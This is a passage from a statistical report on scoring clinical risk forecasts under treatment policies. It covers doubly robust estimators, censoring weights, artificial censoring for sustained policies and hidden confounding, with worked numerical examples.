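Some evaluators exclude cases with extreme propensities. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* states that this redefines the target as the population that remains. Truncation also changes the population, but less obviously. With a cap of 2, the score describes a hospital where a quarter of the patients are high-risk, and no such hospital exists. Excluding the high-risk patients would give a score of 0.090, which at least has a clear meaning because it applies to low-risk patients only. An evaluator who prefers a cap can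 report the score at several caps to show how much it depends on the choice.

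## Theory of filling in the outcomes that were not observed

Weighting uses only the patients who followed the target policy and counts some of them several times. An evaluator can instead keep every patient and estimate, in three steps, the loss each patient's forecast would have had under that policy.

1. Among the cases that followed the target policy, model the expected loss given the recorded facts, h(X) = E[L(Y, p) | X, A = a].
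2. Use the model to predict a loss for every validation case, treated or untreated.
3. Average the predictions.

Boyer and colleagues call this the *conditional-loss estimator*, a name they take from *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022). The estimator requires the same three causal assumptions as weighting.

Among untreated patients, the correct forecast of untreated risk has an average loss of 0.09 in the low-risk group and 0.24 in the high-risk group. Assigning these averages to all 600 low-risk and all 400 high-risk patients gives an overall average of 0.150, the same as weighting. The two methods always agree when the evaluator can count within groups, but they can differ when either relies on a fitted model.

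### Modelling the outcome is enough

A squared error is awkward to model directly. For a forecast of 0.10, it is either 0.81 or 0.01. Boyer and colleagues avoid the problem by expanding the square. Since Y is 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, and

(Y − p)² = Y(1 − 2p) + p².

The evaluator already knows p, so the only thing left to model is the chance of the event under the target policy, m(X) = P(Y = 1 | X, A = a). The conditional loss is then

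h(X) = m(X)(1 − 2p) + p².

A logistic regression fitted to the untreated patients can be used to estimate m(X). The average of m(X) over all patients is the numerator of the O:E ratio. For the AUC, each pair of patients gets the weight m(Xᵢ)(1 − m(Xⱼ)), the chance that patient i would have the event and patient j would not.

Under this formula, if the outcome model m(X) is too high by 0.05, the estimated loss is wrong by 0.05 × (1 − 2p). That error is 0.045 for a forecast of 0.05 and zero for a forecast of 0.5, because the loss at 0.5 is 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

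The main danger is extrapolation. If the doctors had treated all 400 high-risk patients, a regression fitted to the untreated patients would still produce a risk for them by extending the trend it found among low-risk patients. With weighting, an average weight of 0.6 would have shown that untreated high-risk patients were missing. The outcome model has no equivalent check, so the evaluator should check for overlap separately.

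### Combining the two models

The *doubly robust estimator* uses both an outcome model and a propensity model. In the version Boyer and colleagues give, each validation case contributes

h(X) + I(A = a)/e(X) × [L(Y, p) − h(X)],

and the score is the average of these contributions.

The first term, h(X), is the predicted loss, which is available for every case. The term in square brackets is the error in that prediction, which the evaluator can calculate only for cases that followed the target policy. The factor I(A = a)/e(X) is the usual inverse probability weight, which makes the errors among untreated patients also represent the unobserved errors among similar treated patients.

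The next table shows what happens when the models are wrong. The wrong outcome model estimates risks of 0.092 and 0.25 because the analyst forgot to exclude the treated patients. The wrong propensity model gives every patient a 0.6 chance of going untreated, regardless of risk.

| Estimator | Outcome model | Propensity model | Brier score, correct forecast | Brier score, existing-care forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
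| Conditional loss | Wrong | Not used | 0.134 | 0.125 |
| Weighting | Not used | Wrong | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Right | 0.150 | 0.159 |
| Doubly robust | Right | Wrong | 0.150 | 0.159 |
| Doubly robust | Wrong | Wrong | 0.145 | 0.143 |

The estimator recovers both target scores if at least one of its two models is right. If both are wrong, its estimates are closer to the true scores than those of either simpler method, but they still lead to choosing the wrong forecast.

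### Why one error cancels

Take cases with the same X. Let e₀ and h₀ be the true propensity and true conditional loss, and let e and h be the fitted versions. A fraction e₀ of these cases followed the target policy, and their average miss is h₀ − h. The average contribution is therefore h + (e₀/e)(h₀ − h). Subtracting the truth, h₀, leaves the error:

(h₀ − h) × (e₀/e − 1).

The error is the product of two factors. The first is zero if the outcome model is right, and the second is zero if the propensity model is right.

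For the high-risk patients in the last row of the table, the outcome model understates the loss by 0.03 and the second factor is 0.25/0.6 − 1 = −0.58. The error is about −0.018, smaller in magnitude than the −0.03 from the outcome model alone.

But the product isn't always smaller. If the propensity model gave high-risk patients a 0.05 chance of going untreated instead of the true 0.25, the second factor would be 4. With the low-risk propensities right and the same wrong outcome model, the doubly robust score would be 0.198, much further from 0.150 than the conditional-loss estimate of 0.134. So very small fitted propensities are a problem for the doubly robust score too.

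A hidden confounder can bias both models, because both use the same recorded variables. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) therefore estimates bounds on performance instead of a single score.

### Flexible models and sample splitting

The product of the two errors matters most when the evaluator uses machine learning. Flexible methods such as random forests can capture relationships that a simple regression would miss, but their error usually shrinks more slowly. The random error in an average shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, while a flexible model's error might shrink only like 1/n^¼. With 10,000 cases, these are 0.01 and 0.1. A conditional-loss estimate would have the larger error. The doubly robust error is roughly 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, no larger than the random error. If the product shrinks even slightly faster than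 1/√n, it becomes negligible relative to the random error in large samples, and ordinary confidence intervals are valid.

The correction can still fail if the outcome model overfits. If the model memorises every untreated patient's outcome, its errors on those patients are all zero, so the correction disappears and the score depends on the model's predictions for everyone else, however inaccurate they are. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) describes the standard remedy, *cross-fitting*. The evaluator fits both models on one half of the validation data, computes the score on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results.

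*An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) notes that the weighted residuals sum to zero if the evaluator fits a linear outcome model with an intercept by least squares, using the inverse probability weights. The plain average of the predictions is then doubly robust for the event frequency without a separate correction. For the Brier score, the regression would also have to include the forecast as a predictor.

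### Error rates, precision and calibration

The evaluator can apply the correction to the outcome instead of the loss. Each case gets a *pseudo-outcome*,

Ỹ = m(X) + I(A = a)/e(X) × [Y − m(X)],

and the doubly robust Brier score is the average of Ỹ(1 − 2p) + p².

Individual pseudo-outcomes can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. When both models are correct, an untreated high-risk patient gets 2.8 if the event happened and −1.2 if it did not, while a treated one gets 0.4. Over the 400 high-risk patients, these values add up to 160, the number of events expected if nobody were treated. Only sums and averages of pseudo-outcomes are meaningful. Replacing Y with Ỹ in (Y − p)² would give a Brier score of 0.449 instead of 0.150, because Ỹ² is not equal to Ỹ.

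Coston and colleagues use this quantity to correct several other measures. Suppose the forecast flags every case above some threshold.

- The *true positive rate*, the share of people who would have the event whom the forecast flags, is the sum of Ỹ over flagged cases divided by its sum over all cases.
- The *false positive rate*, the same share among people who would not have the event, uses 1 − Ỹ in both sums.
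- *Precision*, the event frequency among flagged cases, is the average Ỹ among them.
- For calibration, the evaluator averages Ỹ among cases whose forecasts fall in a given bin and compares the result with the forecasts there.

With a threshold of 0.30, the correct forecast flags the high-risk patients and gets these results.

| Measure | Uncorrected | Untreated patients only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
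| True positive rate | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| False positive rate | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for a calibration bin is the average of Ỹ in the bin plus or minus 1.96 × √(variance of Ỹ ÷ number of cases). For the 400 high-risk patients, the variance is 0.96, so the interval is 0.40 ± 0.10. The 100 untreated patients alone would give an equally wide interval, so filling in outcomes for the other 300 added no information about untreated risk in this bin. An analyst who treated all 400 values as real observations would report an interval half as wide as it should be.

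Intervals for the error rates are harder to derive, because each rate is a ratio of two estimates. Mishler and colleagues derive them, and their formula gives a standard error of about 0.04 for the true positive rate of 0.73. They also show that the evaluator needs only the forecast's output, which helps with commercial tools whose workings are secret. They include this output among the recorded facts in both models, which makes exchangeability more believable if staff relied on it when deciding whom to treat. But if staff treated everyone above a cut-off, positivity would fail.

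### When the outcome model resembles the forecast

This approach tests the forecast p with the help of an outcome model m. Coston and colleagues give the two models separate symbols, but they are easy to confuse. When the target is untreated risk, both models estimate the same quantity, so a developer may be tempted to use one model for both purposes.

For the Brier score, the conditional-loss estimator is the average of

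m(1 − m) + (p − m)².

Only the second term depends on the forecast, so the forecast closest to the outcome model gets the best score. If the two are identical, the O:E ratio is exactly 1 and calibration looks perfect, even if both are badly wrong. This happened in the first row of the earlier table, where the faulty outcome model matched the existing-care forecast, which scored 0.125.

The doubly robust correction reduces this circularity because it compares the outcome model with real outcomes, but it removes the circularity only if the weights are right. In the last row of that table, the weights were wrong, and the forecast that matched the outcome model still scored best.

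*In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (2023) calls this favouritism *congeniality bias* and tests for it in criteria for choosing between models of treatment effects. Some criteria that compared candidates directly with another fitted model clearly favoured candidates built in the same way as that model. Criteria based on pseudo-outcomes showed less of this bias, and a doubly robust one was among the least affected. The paper studied models of treatment effects rather than risks, but the mechanism is the same.

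Some applied studies are exposed to this problem. The prostate cancer study, *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, scored its forecasts on a cohort simulated from a causal model of the same patients' records. It states that this is not external validation. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the simulated patients, so they leave out uncertainty about the causal model itself. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* likewise calculated survival times under the target policy and scored its forecasts against them with standard methods. A finding of good calibration in such a test holds only if the assumed treatment effects are right.

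*When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a better check, which compares the average prediction in each bin with a doubly robust estimate of the event frequency in that bin. It uses this check because its predictions don't include a correction term.

An evaluator can also fit a new outcome model on the validation data, using more variables than the forecast does and a different kind of algorithm. Reporting the weighted, conditional-loss and doubly robust scores side by side helps too. Boyer and colleagues treat a large gap between them as a sign that at least one model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right, because a hidden confounder could bias all three scores in the same direction.

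### Choosing between models

Developers use scores to build forecasts as well as to judge finished ones. In cross-validation, they keep the candidate with the best average score on the held-back data. Boyer and colleagues argue that developers should use the corrected score for this selection. Otherwise, a developer could fit every candidate to untreated risk and then select the one closest to risk under existing care.

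Corrected comparisons are noisier, and this could tempt people back to the uncorrected score. The corrected difference in Brier score between forecasts p₁ and p₂ is the average of

p₁² − p₂² − 2Ỹ(p₁ − p₂).

For the thousand patients, the correct forecast leads by 0.009 on the corrected score, with a standard error of about 0.006. The existing-care forecast leads by the same amount on the uncorrected score, with a standard error of less than 0.003. By the usual standards, only the uncorrected lead is statistically significant, even though it favors the wrong forecast. A developer with many candidates and little data should therefore expect several of them to be effectively tied on the corrected score.

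### AUC, calibration curves and survival

Boyer and colleagues prove double robustness for average losses such as the Brier score. They also report a doubly robust AUC, but leave the derivations for the AUC and the calibration curve to future work.

Much of the theory for the AUC already existed for the closely related problem of estimating the AUC in one population when outcomes are available in another. *Doubly Robust Augmented Model Accuracy Transfer Inference with High Dimensional Features* (2022) and *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) give doubly robust estimators for this problem. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) adds cross-fitting and standard errors. It estimates true and false positive rates over a grid of thresholds and joins them into a curve, then gets the standard error from a separate estimator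 that estimates the area directly.

The same approach works for a changed policy. If the forecast is fixed, the evaluator can give each pair of patients the weight Ỹᵢ(1 − Ỹⱼ), which has the correct average if either model is correct. For data from randomised trials, *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) uses an outcome model learned from the control group so that the treated group can also help estimate the AUC without treatment.

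*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) extends the correction for average losses to cases where outcomes are selectively missing and the forecast will also be used in a different population. Methods for assessing calibration have advanced less. The doubly robust versions from Coston and colleagues and from *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough* both group forecasts into bins rather than estimating a smooth curve.

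Survival outcomes are harder because follow-up often ends before the event. *Debiased machine learning for counterfactual survival functionals based on left-truncated right-censored data* (Morenz, Wolock and Carone, 2024) gives a method for estimating any average of a function of the event time and the patient's characteristics under a stated treatment. One such average is the Brier score at a fixed horizon, such as five years. The method also accounts for patients missing from the data because they had the event before they could enrol.

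The protection against wrong models is more limited here. One of the two estimators still works if the models of treatment and of loss to follow-up are both wrong, but it needs correct models of the event times and of when people entered the study. Modelling can't make up for follow-up that is too short. To score ten-year forecasts, the evaluator needs some patients of every kind who could have been followed for ten years.

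Practice lags behind this theory. The *ipeval* package from van Egeraat and colleagues uses weighting. *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments* (2026) uses a doubly robust method to build forecasts for intensive-care patients but tests them with a weighted Brier score. In that test, two competing methods that used only outcome models overpredicted 48-hour survival by 5.6 and 6.7 percentage points. They worked backwards one time step at a time, and small errors at each step added up. The doubly robust forecast was within 2.6 points of the benchmark, but the benchmark was a weighted estimate and would be wrong if the weights were wrong.

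## Theory of censoring when people leave the policy part-way

In the examples so far, doctors decided on treatment once, at the start, and the records held every patient's outcome. A ten-year forecast is harder to test because some patients move away or reach the end of the study before their ten years are up, and others go untreated for three years and then start a drug. Evaluators can handle both problems by ending a patient's follow-up when they leave the study or start the drug, and giving extra weight to similar patients whose follow-up continues.

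### When follow-up ends early

*Censoring* means that a person's follow-up ends before the event has happened. Suppose 100 patients each have a two-year forecast. In the first year, 20 have the event. At the end of that year, 40 of the remaining 80 move away for reasons unrelated to their health. Of the 40 who stay, 10 have the event in the second year. The 40 who left would presumably have had 10 events too, so the two-year risk is 40 in 100.

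An analyst who drops the leavers finds 30 events among 60 patients. That frequency is too high because patients with early events had less time to leave. Counting the leavers as event-free gives 30 events among 100 patients, which is too low.

Graf and colleagues proposed the standard correction in 1999. Let G(t) be the probability that a person is still in follow-up at time t. In a Brier score for horizon t, each person's squared error gets one of these weights:

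- 1/G(s) if the records show an event at time s, before the horizon;
- 1/G(t) if the person is still in follow-up and event-free at the horizon;
- 0 if follow-up ended earlier without an event.

Patients with an event in the first year only had to stay until their event, so they get a weight of 1. Half of the event-free patients stayed on after that year, so patients whose outcome is known from the second year get a weight of 2. The weighted totals are 20 + 20 = 40 patients with an event and 60 without.

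The next table gives the Brier scores of three forecasts, each of which assigns the same risk to all 100 patients.

| Treatment of the leavers | Event frequency | Forecast 0.30 | Forecast 0.40 | Forecast 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Counted as event-free | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Weighted | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Only the weighted score favours the correct forecast. Among people who would have the event at time s, a fraction G(s) are still in follow-up when it happens, and the weight 1/G(s) cancels that fraction. The same cancellation works for people who are event-free at the horizon. The proof is the earlier one for reweighting, with "still in follow-up" in place of "received action a". It assumes that leaving is unrelated to the event and that G(t) is above zero.

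Evaluators usually estimate G with the *Kaplan–Meier* method. At each time somebody leaves, they calculate the fraction of those present who stay, then multiply these fractions together. Here people leave at only one time, so G is 40/80 = 0.5.

### Whether the weighted score is still proper

The Kaplan–Meier method gives everyone the same G, which can make the score improper. For example, if we add a second group of 100 patients with the same risks, none of whom leaves, then 160 patients are event-free after the first year and 120 of them stay. The pooled G is therefore 0.75, and patients with a later outcome get a weight of 1.33 in both groups.

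The true risk is 0.40 in each group, and a forecast of 0.40 for everyone scores 0.240. A wrong forecast of 0.45 for the first group and 0.37 for the second scores better, at 0.238. With a separate G for each group (0.5 and 1), the true forecast still scores 0.240, but the wrong one scores 0.242.

According to *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022), Rindt and colleagues established the general result in 2022 that the usual weighted Brier score is proper only if censoring is unrelated both to the event time and to the patients' characteristics. Gerds and Schumacher had already given the remedy in 2006, letting G depend on those characteristics. Their weighted score converges to the right value in large samples if the model for G is correct. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) proves that a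 broad class of censored scores is proper under the same conditions. These results concern different weights, so they do not conflict.

Part of the dispute is over the term "independent censoring". Zobolas and colleagues use it to mean that leaving is unrelated to the event. Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call that condition "random censoring" and use "independent censoring" to mean that leaving is unrelated to the event among people with the same recorded characteristics. Neither condition holds if a hidden factor affects both leaving and the event. Kaplan–Meier weights can then stay wrong however large the sample gets, as *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) notes.

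Zobolas and colleagues disagree, arguing that the score can be improper even when leaving is unrelated to health and G is known exactly, if the study ends before everyone has had the event. In their formula for the expected score, the true event-free share at the horizon, S(t), becomes S(t) − ε/G(t), where ε is the share of people who have neither had the event nor been censored by the end of the study. A forecast that overstates risk would then get the best expected score.

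This argument seems wrong for any horizon before the end of the study. The formula averages over people who have the event and people whom censoring removes, but it omits those who have neither, whom real records include as event-free at the horizon. If the study of the first 100 patients closed just after two years, ε would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the formula would give an event-free share of 0.60 − 0.30/0.50 = 0, so the best forecast would be a risk of 1. In the actual weighted score, each of the 30 event-free patients counts twice, and the best forecast is a risk of 0.40.

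In their simulations, wrong forecasts did sometimes score better than right ones. With ten patients per test set, this happened in 45 per cent of runs at the earliest horizon, where their theory predicts the smallest bias. It happened in under 2 per cent of runs with 250 patients or more. A more likely cause is that they set each horizon at a percentile of the observed times in the same test set, which fixes in advance how many patients fall on each side. With known weights and a horizon chosen beforehand, the weighted score is right on average at any sample size.

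In a further simulation with a fixed end date, the problem persisted even with 10,000 patients. Here a late percentile of the observed times would often be the end date itself, and no patient is followed past it.

The end of follow-up limits every score. Jonkers and colleagues point out that with two years of follow-up, a five-year probability depends on extrapolation, so no score based on those records can test it. Shortly before the end of follow-up, G is small, so the weights are large and the score is noisy. Zobolas and colleagues give advice that is sensible whether or not their theory is right. They recommend test sets of at least 50 to 100 people and, for scores averaged over many horizons, stopping at about the 80th percentile of follow-up.

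### Weights that depend on the forecast

The weights must also be the same for every forecast being compared. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (2023) extends four scores to censored data and proves that they are proper if a weight parameter is correct. The correct value depends on the unknown true distribution of event times, so an evaluator may be tempted to take it from the forecast being scored.

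In four simulated settings, Jonkers and colleagues compared the true distribution with four wrong forecasts. When they scored each forecast with weights taken from that forecast, the censored log score ranked the true distribution second in three settings, and one version of the Brier score ranked it last in one. With the correct weights, both scores ranked it first in all four settings. Weights taken from a forecast can improve its score by changing how much each outcome counts.

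Their own Brier score multiplies the usual weights by G(t), so no weight exceeds 1. This makes the score less noisy and keeps it proper. But if G varies between patients, the score gives less weight to the kinds of patients who tend to leave, so it no longer estimates the Brier score for the whole population.

*Survival Models* (2024) shows that suitable reweighting turns any strictly proper score for ordinary outcomes, not just the Brier score, into a strictly proper censored score, including when several kinds of event compete. The log score can also be used without weights. It uses the predicted probability density at the event time for people who had the event, and the predicted chance of remaining event-free for people who left. Zobolas and colleagues found that the log score separated good models from bad ones better than the Brier score did. However, it requires leaving to be unrelated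 to the event given the forecast's inputs, and people often leave a treatment policy because of something that happened after the forecast.

### Which data to use for the weights

Researchers disagree about whether to estimate G from the data used to build the forecast, the data used to test it, or both. Fitting a flexible model on the test data risks overfitting, but the weights have to reflect the censoring in the test data.

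Prince, Bommert and colleagues (2025), in *On the estimation of inverse-probability-of-censoring weights*, simulated 1,000 data sets for each of several scenarios and compared the weighted Brier score with its true value. When censoring was unrelated to patients' characteristics, the choice of data for estimating G made no systematic difference. When censoring was related to those characteristics, estimating G from the test data usually gave slightly more accurate scores. With 100 or more patients, a regression model for G did better than the Kaplan–Meier method, which ignores patients' characteristics. In records of 121,798 women with breast cancer, 93 per cent of whom had censored outcomes, all three choices of data gave very similar scores.

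These comparisons used random splits of a single data set, so people left both parts for the same reasons. They do not show that a hospital can use weights estimated at the distant clinic that built the forecast. Keogh, Diaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2025), in *The super learner for time-to-event outcomes*, estimate the censoring probabilities in the held-back data on which they compare candidate models. Jonkers and colleagues suggest fitting the censoring models on a separate sample or by cross-fitting, and using the same fitted models for every forecast. Cross-fitting seems the best choice when the model for G is flexible, because it estimates the weights in the population being scored without using a person's own record to fit their weight.

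### Ending follow-up at the first departure

The same approach works for a target policy that people have to sustain, such as "never start the drug" or "start now and stay on it". Keogh and van Geloven assume that the validation data record treatment and health at regular visits, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Their method has four steps.

1. Find the first visit at which a patient's treatment differs from the target policy, and end the patient's follow-up there. A patient who departs at visit 0 contributes no follow-up.
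2. Among patients who have followed the policy so far, model the probability of following it at the current visit, given their recorded history up to that visit.
3. For each patient, multiply the inverses of these probabilities over all visits up to the time of interest.
4. Multiply the result by the inverse of the probability of still being in ordinary follow-up at that time.

Ending follow-up in this way is called *artificial censoring*. The hospital may well know what happened to the patient later, but that outcome occurred under a different policy.

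In symbols, the weight at time t is

W(t) = 1/G_c(t) × the product over visits k ≤ t of 1/P(A_k = a_k | policy followed before visit k, history up to visit k).

Here A_k is the patient's treatment at visit k, a_k is the treatment under the target policy, and G_c(t) is the probability that ordinary censoring has not ended follow-up by time t. Multiplying the two parts assumes that ordinary and artificial censoring are independent. Keogh and van Geloven also assume that ordinary censoring is the same for everyone, but note that an evaluator can relax this assumption.

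An evaluator usually fits one logistic regression to all the visits together. *Evaluating predictions under longitudinal interventions*, a guide to the ipeval package, uses simulated data on 50,000 patients and five visits. Its regression predicts treatment from the current value of a health marker and treatment at the previous visit. The package can also model ordinary censoring using variables measured over time.

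### One patient's weight over three visits

Consider a three-year forecast under the policy "never start the drug", with visits at the start and after one and two years. One patient's blood tests get worse over time, which makes her doctor more likely to prescribe the drug. The model gives her these probabilities of remaining untreated:

| Visit | Probability of remaining untreated | Product so far | Policy weight until the next visit |
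|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 1 (one year) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.50 |
| 2 (two years) | 0.4 | 0.16 | 6.25 |

Her full weight in the Brier score also depends on ordinary censoring and on when, if ever, she has the event.

| What happens to her | Policy weight | G_c | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after 6 months | 1.25 | 0.95 | 1.32 |
| Event after 18 months | 2.50 | 0.90 | 2.78 |
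| Event after 30 months | 6.25 | 0.85 | 7.35 |
| No event by three years | 6.25 | 0.80 | 7.81 |
| Starts the drug at visit 2 | – | – | 0 |

An event after 18 months has a weight of 2.78 because the patient had to remain untreated at only two visits before it. Her final policy weight of 6.25 would also adjust for a decision she never faced.

### Why baseline weights are not enough

A simpler method estimates each patient's probability of staying on the policy using only data recorded at the start. It fails when later health affects later treatment.

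In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients look identical at the start. A year later, none has had the event, but half have a bad blood test. Doctors then treat 75 per cent of the patients with a bad test and 20 per cent of the others. Without treatment, the risk over the following year would be 0.40 after a bad test and 0.10 otherwise, so the correct no-treatment forecast at the start is 0.25 for everyone.

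| Blood test at one year | Patients | Still untreated | Events among the untreated | Weight from the test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 500 | 125 | 50 | 4 |
| Good | 500 | 400 | 40 | 1.25 |

All 525 untreated patients looked identical at the start, so weights based on the starting data are the same for all of them. The event frequency stays at 90/525 = 0.17, and the correct forecast gets an O:E ratio of 0.69. Kaplan–Meier weights have the same problem. Weights based on the blood test give 50 × 4 + 40 × 1.25 = 250 events per 1,000 patients, and the ratio is 1.00. Even much more detail from the first visit might not help, because the doctors responded to the later blood test.

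The blood test is a *time-dependent confounder* because it predicts the outcome and influences later treatment. Earlier treatment often affects such a variable too. Suppose the target policy is "start the drug now and stay on it", and the drug cuts the share of bad tests at one year from 50 to 20 per cent. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same one-year test result would miss the benefit the drug gives by improving the test. Weighting avoids this mistake because it starts with the patients who took the drug at visit 0, 20 per cent of whom have a bad test, and corrects only for which of them continued.

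As with a single treatment decision, the weights can use facts that the forecast leaves out, here the later blood tests.

### Survival versions of the scores

Keogh and van Geloven give a weighted version of each usual measure. In the table, s is the time of an event no later than the horizon t.

| Measure | Whose records count | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio and grouped calibration | Everyone, until they leave | Policy weight, updated at each visit |
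| Brier score | Person with an event at s | W(s) |
| Brier score | Person event-free at t | W(t) |
| c-index | Person with an event at s, paired with a person event-free at s | W(s) for the first × W(s) for the second |
| AUC at t | Person with an event at s, paired with a person event-free at t | W(s) for the first × W(t) for the second |

The observed frequency in the *O:E ratio* comes from a weighted Kaplan–Meier calculation, this time for the event. At each event time, the evaluator divides the weight of the people who have the event by the total weight of the people still present, and subtracts the result from 1. Multiplying the remaining fractions gives the event-free share. Without policy weights, the 100 patients from the first example give 80/100 × 30/40 = 0.60, so the risk is again 0.40. If ordinary censoring is unrelated to the event, this calculation already accounts for it and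 needs only the policy weights.

The calculation also uses data from people who later leave the policy. If the patient in the three-visit example starts the drug at visit 2, she still counts for the first two years, with a weight of 1.25 in the first and 2.50 in the second, but she contributes nothing to the Brier score at three years.

To assess *grouped calibration*, the evaluator repeats the weighted Kaplan–Meier calculation within each group of patients with similar forecasts. A group can have very few people left by the horizon, especially if most patients with high forecasts get treatment.

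The *Brier score* is the sum of the weighted squared errors divided by the number of patients. The *scaled Brier score* must use the weighted event frequency under the target policy as its reference, because the raw frequency reflects the observed policy.

The c-index and the AUC at t compare different pairs of people. The c-index counts a pair as correct if the person with the earlier event has the higher forecast. The other person only has to be event-free and on the policy at the time s of that event. Under ordinary censoring with a common G, as in *Source projection for calibrated transfer learning in survival prediction* (2026), each pair gets a weight of 1/G(s)². Under artificial censoring, the two people have different histories and therefore different weights. For the AUC at t, the other person has to stay on the policy until the horizon, so fewer pairs are usable and the weights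 tend to be larger.

The AUC is nevertheless the better measure for a forecast of risk by a fixed date. Lillelund and colleagues note that no common version of the c-index is proper for such forecasts, so a wrong ranking can score higher than the correct one. Suppose patients of type A have a 0.3 chance of an event, always in the first year, and patients of type B have a 0.4 chance, always in the fifth. A correct five-year forecast ranks B above A. In a pair with one patient of each type, A has the first event with probability 0.30, and B does with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The c-index for these pairs is therefore 0.28/0.58 = 0.48 for the correct forecast and 0.52 for the reverse ranking. The AUC just after five years uses only the pairs in which one patient has had an event and the other has not. The patient with the event is B with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and A with probability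 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the correct forecast scores 0.28/0.46 = 0.61.

### Exchangeability and positivity at every visit

For a sustained policy, exchangeability has to hold at each visit. Among patients who are event-free, have followed the policy so far and have the same recorded history, the treatment decision must be unrelated to when they would have the event under the policy. In the blood-test example, doctors who treated some patients with a bad test and not others must have had no information about their risk beyond the recorded history. The assumption would be violated if an unrecorded call from a worried patient between visits led to a prescription.

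Long follow-up therefore creates more opportunities for hidden confounding. Baseline data might be enough for a credible comparison at the first decision, but the evaluator also needs up-to-date records of whatever influenced the tenth. Treatment start and stop dates must also be accurate, because they determine when follow-up ends.

Positivity also has to hold at each visit. Keogh and van Geloven state it as

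0 < P(A_k = a_k | history up to visit k, policy followed before visit k) < 1.

Only the lower limit matters when scoring a forecast for a single policy. If everyone is certain to remain untreated at some visit, nobody leaves the "never start" policy there and the weights do not change. But if doctors always prescribe the drug once a test result passes some threshold, positivity fails for patients above it, because none of them remain untreated. This can happen at visit 4 even if treatment varied widely at visit 0.

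### Why long policies leave few people

Patients can leave the policy at each visit, so the probability that a patient is still on it is the product of the probabilities of staying at each visit so far. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients have a 0.9 probability of staying at each visit and the other 500 have a 0.7 probability. Ignoring events and ordinary censoring, the expected numbers still on the policy are as follows.

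| Visits | Patients still on the policy | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 1.4 | 788 |
| 5 | 379 | 5.9 | 262 |
| 10 | 188 | 35 | 52 |

After ten visits, about 14 of the remaining 188 patients come from the second half, and they have to represent all 500 who started in it. After twenty visits, the expected number from that half is less than one, so there would usually be no patients left in it to weight, even though every decision comfortably satisfied positivity.

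Artificial censoring also reduces the number of events. In one of Keogh and van Geloven's simulations, 3,000 patients had about 1,980 events under the observed policy. After censoring, 1,122 were left for testing the "never treated" forecast and 534 for the "always treated" one. If the evaluator also splits the data for cross-validation, the model for the weights may become unstable in each part.

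*Stabilised* weights are commonly used to reduce the spread of the weights when estimating treatment effects. They replace the 1 in the numerator with the probability of following the policy given the forecast's inputs. Keogh and van Geloven use unstabilised weights for validation. Stabilised weights would not correct the score for the thousand patients from the start of the report. The risk group was both the forecast's input and the only confounder, so the numerator and denominator would be equal and every weight would be 1, giving the subset score of 0.115 instead of the target score of 0.150.

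Keogh and van Geloven advise evaluators to consider only policies that enough people followed, and suggest describing the policy more pragmatically. For instance, a policy that permits short gaps in treatment would keep more people than one that requires every dose. The ipeval package also lets an evaluator fix treatment at the first two visits and leave later treatment open. Each weight then includes only two probabilities, but the score applies to a forecast of outcomes when doctors withhold the drug at those visits and treat as usual afterwards.

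## Theory of strong confounding: how far corrected scores go wrong and what bounds can say

Weighting, outcome models and doubly robust estimators all rely on exchangeability, so a hidden confounder can bias all three. An evaluator can't measure that bias from the records, but can work out what it depends on and how large it could be.

### The error within a group of similar patients

Take a group of patients with the same recorded facts, and let the target policy be "treat nobody". Four quantities matter:

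- π, the share of the group that doctors treated;
- r₀, the event frequency among the untreated patients;
- r₁, the risk the treated patients would have had without treatment;
- t, the event frequency among the treated patients, with treatment.

With no treatment, the group's event rate would be (1 − π)r₀ + πr₁. Weighting uses r₀ for everyone, so its error is

r₀ − [(1 − π)r₀ + πr₁] = −π(r₁ − r₀).

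The uncorrected rate is (1 − π)r₀ + πt, so its error is

−π(r₁ − t).

The difference r₁ − r₀ is the hidden gap in untreated risk between treated and untreated patients. The difference r₁ − t is the treatment's effect on those who received it. Both errors contain the factor π, so correction increases the error in a group when the hidden gap is larger than the treatment effect. Adding more patients of the same kind would not reduce either error.

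For a forecast p, an error in the event rate changes the Brier score by that error times (1 − 2p), just as an error in the outcome model did. If doctors favour sicker patients, the weighted rate is too low, which makes the Brier score look too good for forecasts below 0.5 and too bad for forecasts above 0.5. Most medical risks are well below 0.5, so this kind of hidden confounding will usually make calibration look bad and the Brier score look good.

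### A hidden difference among the high-risk patients

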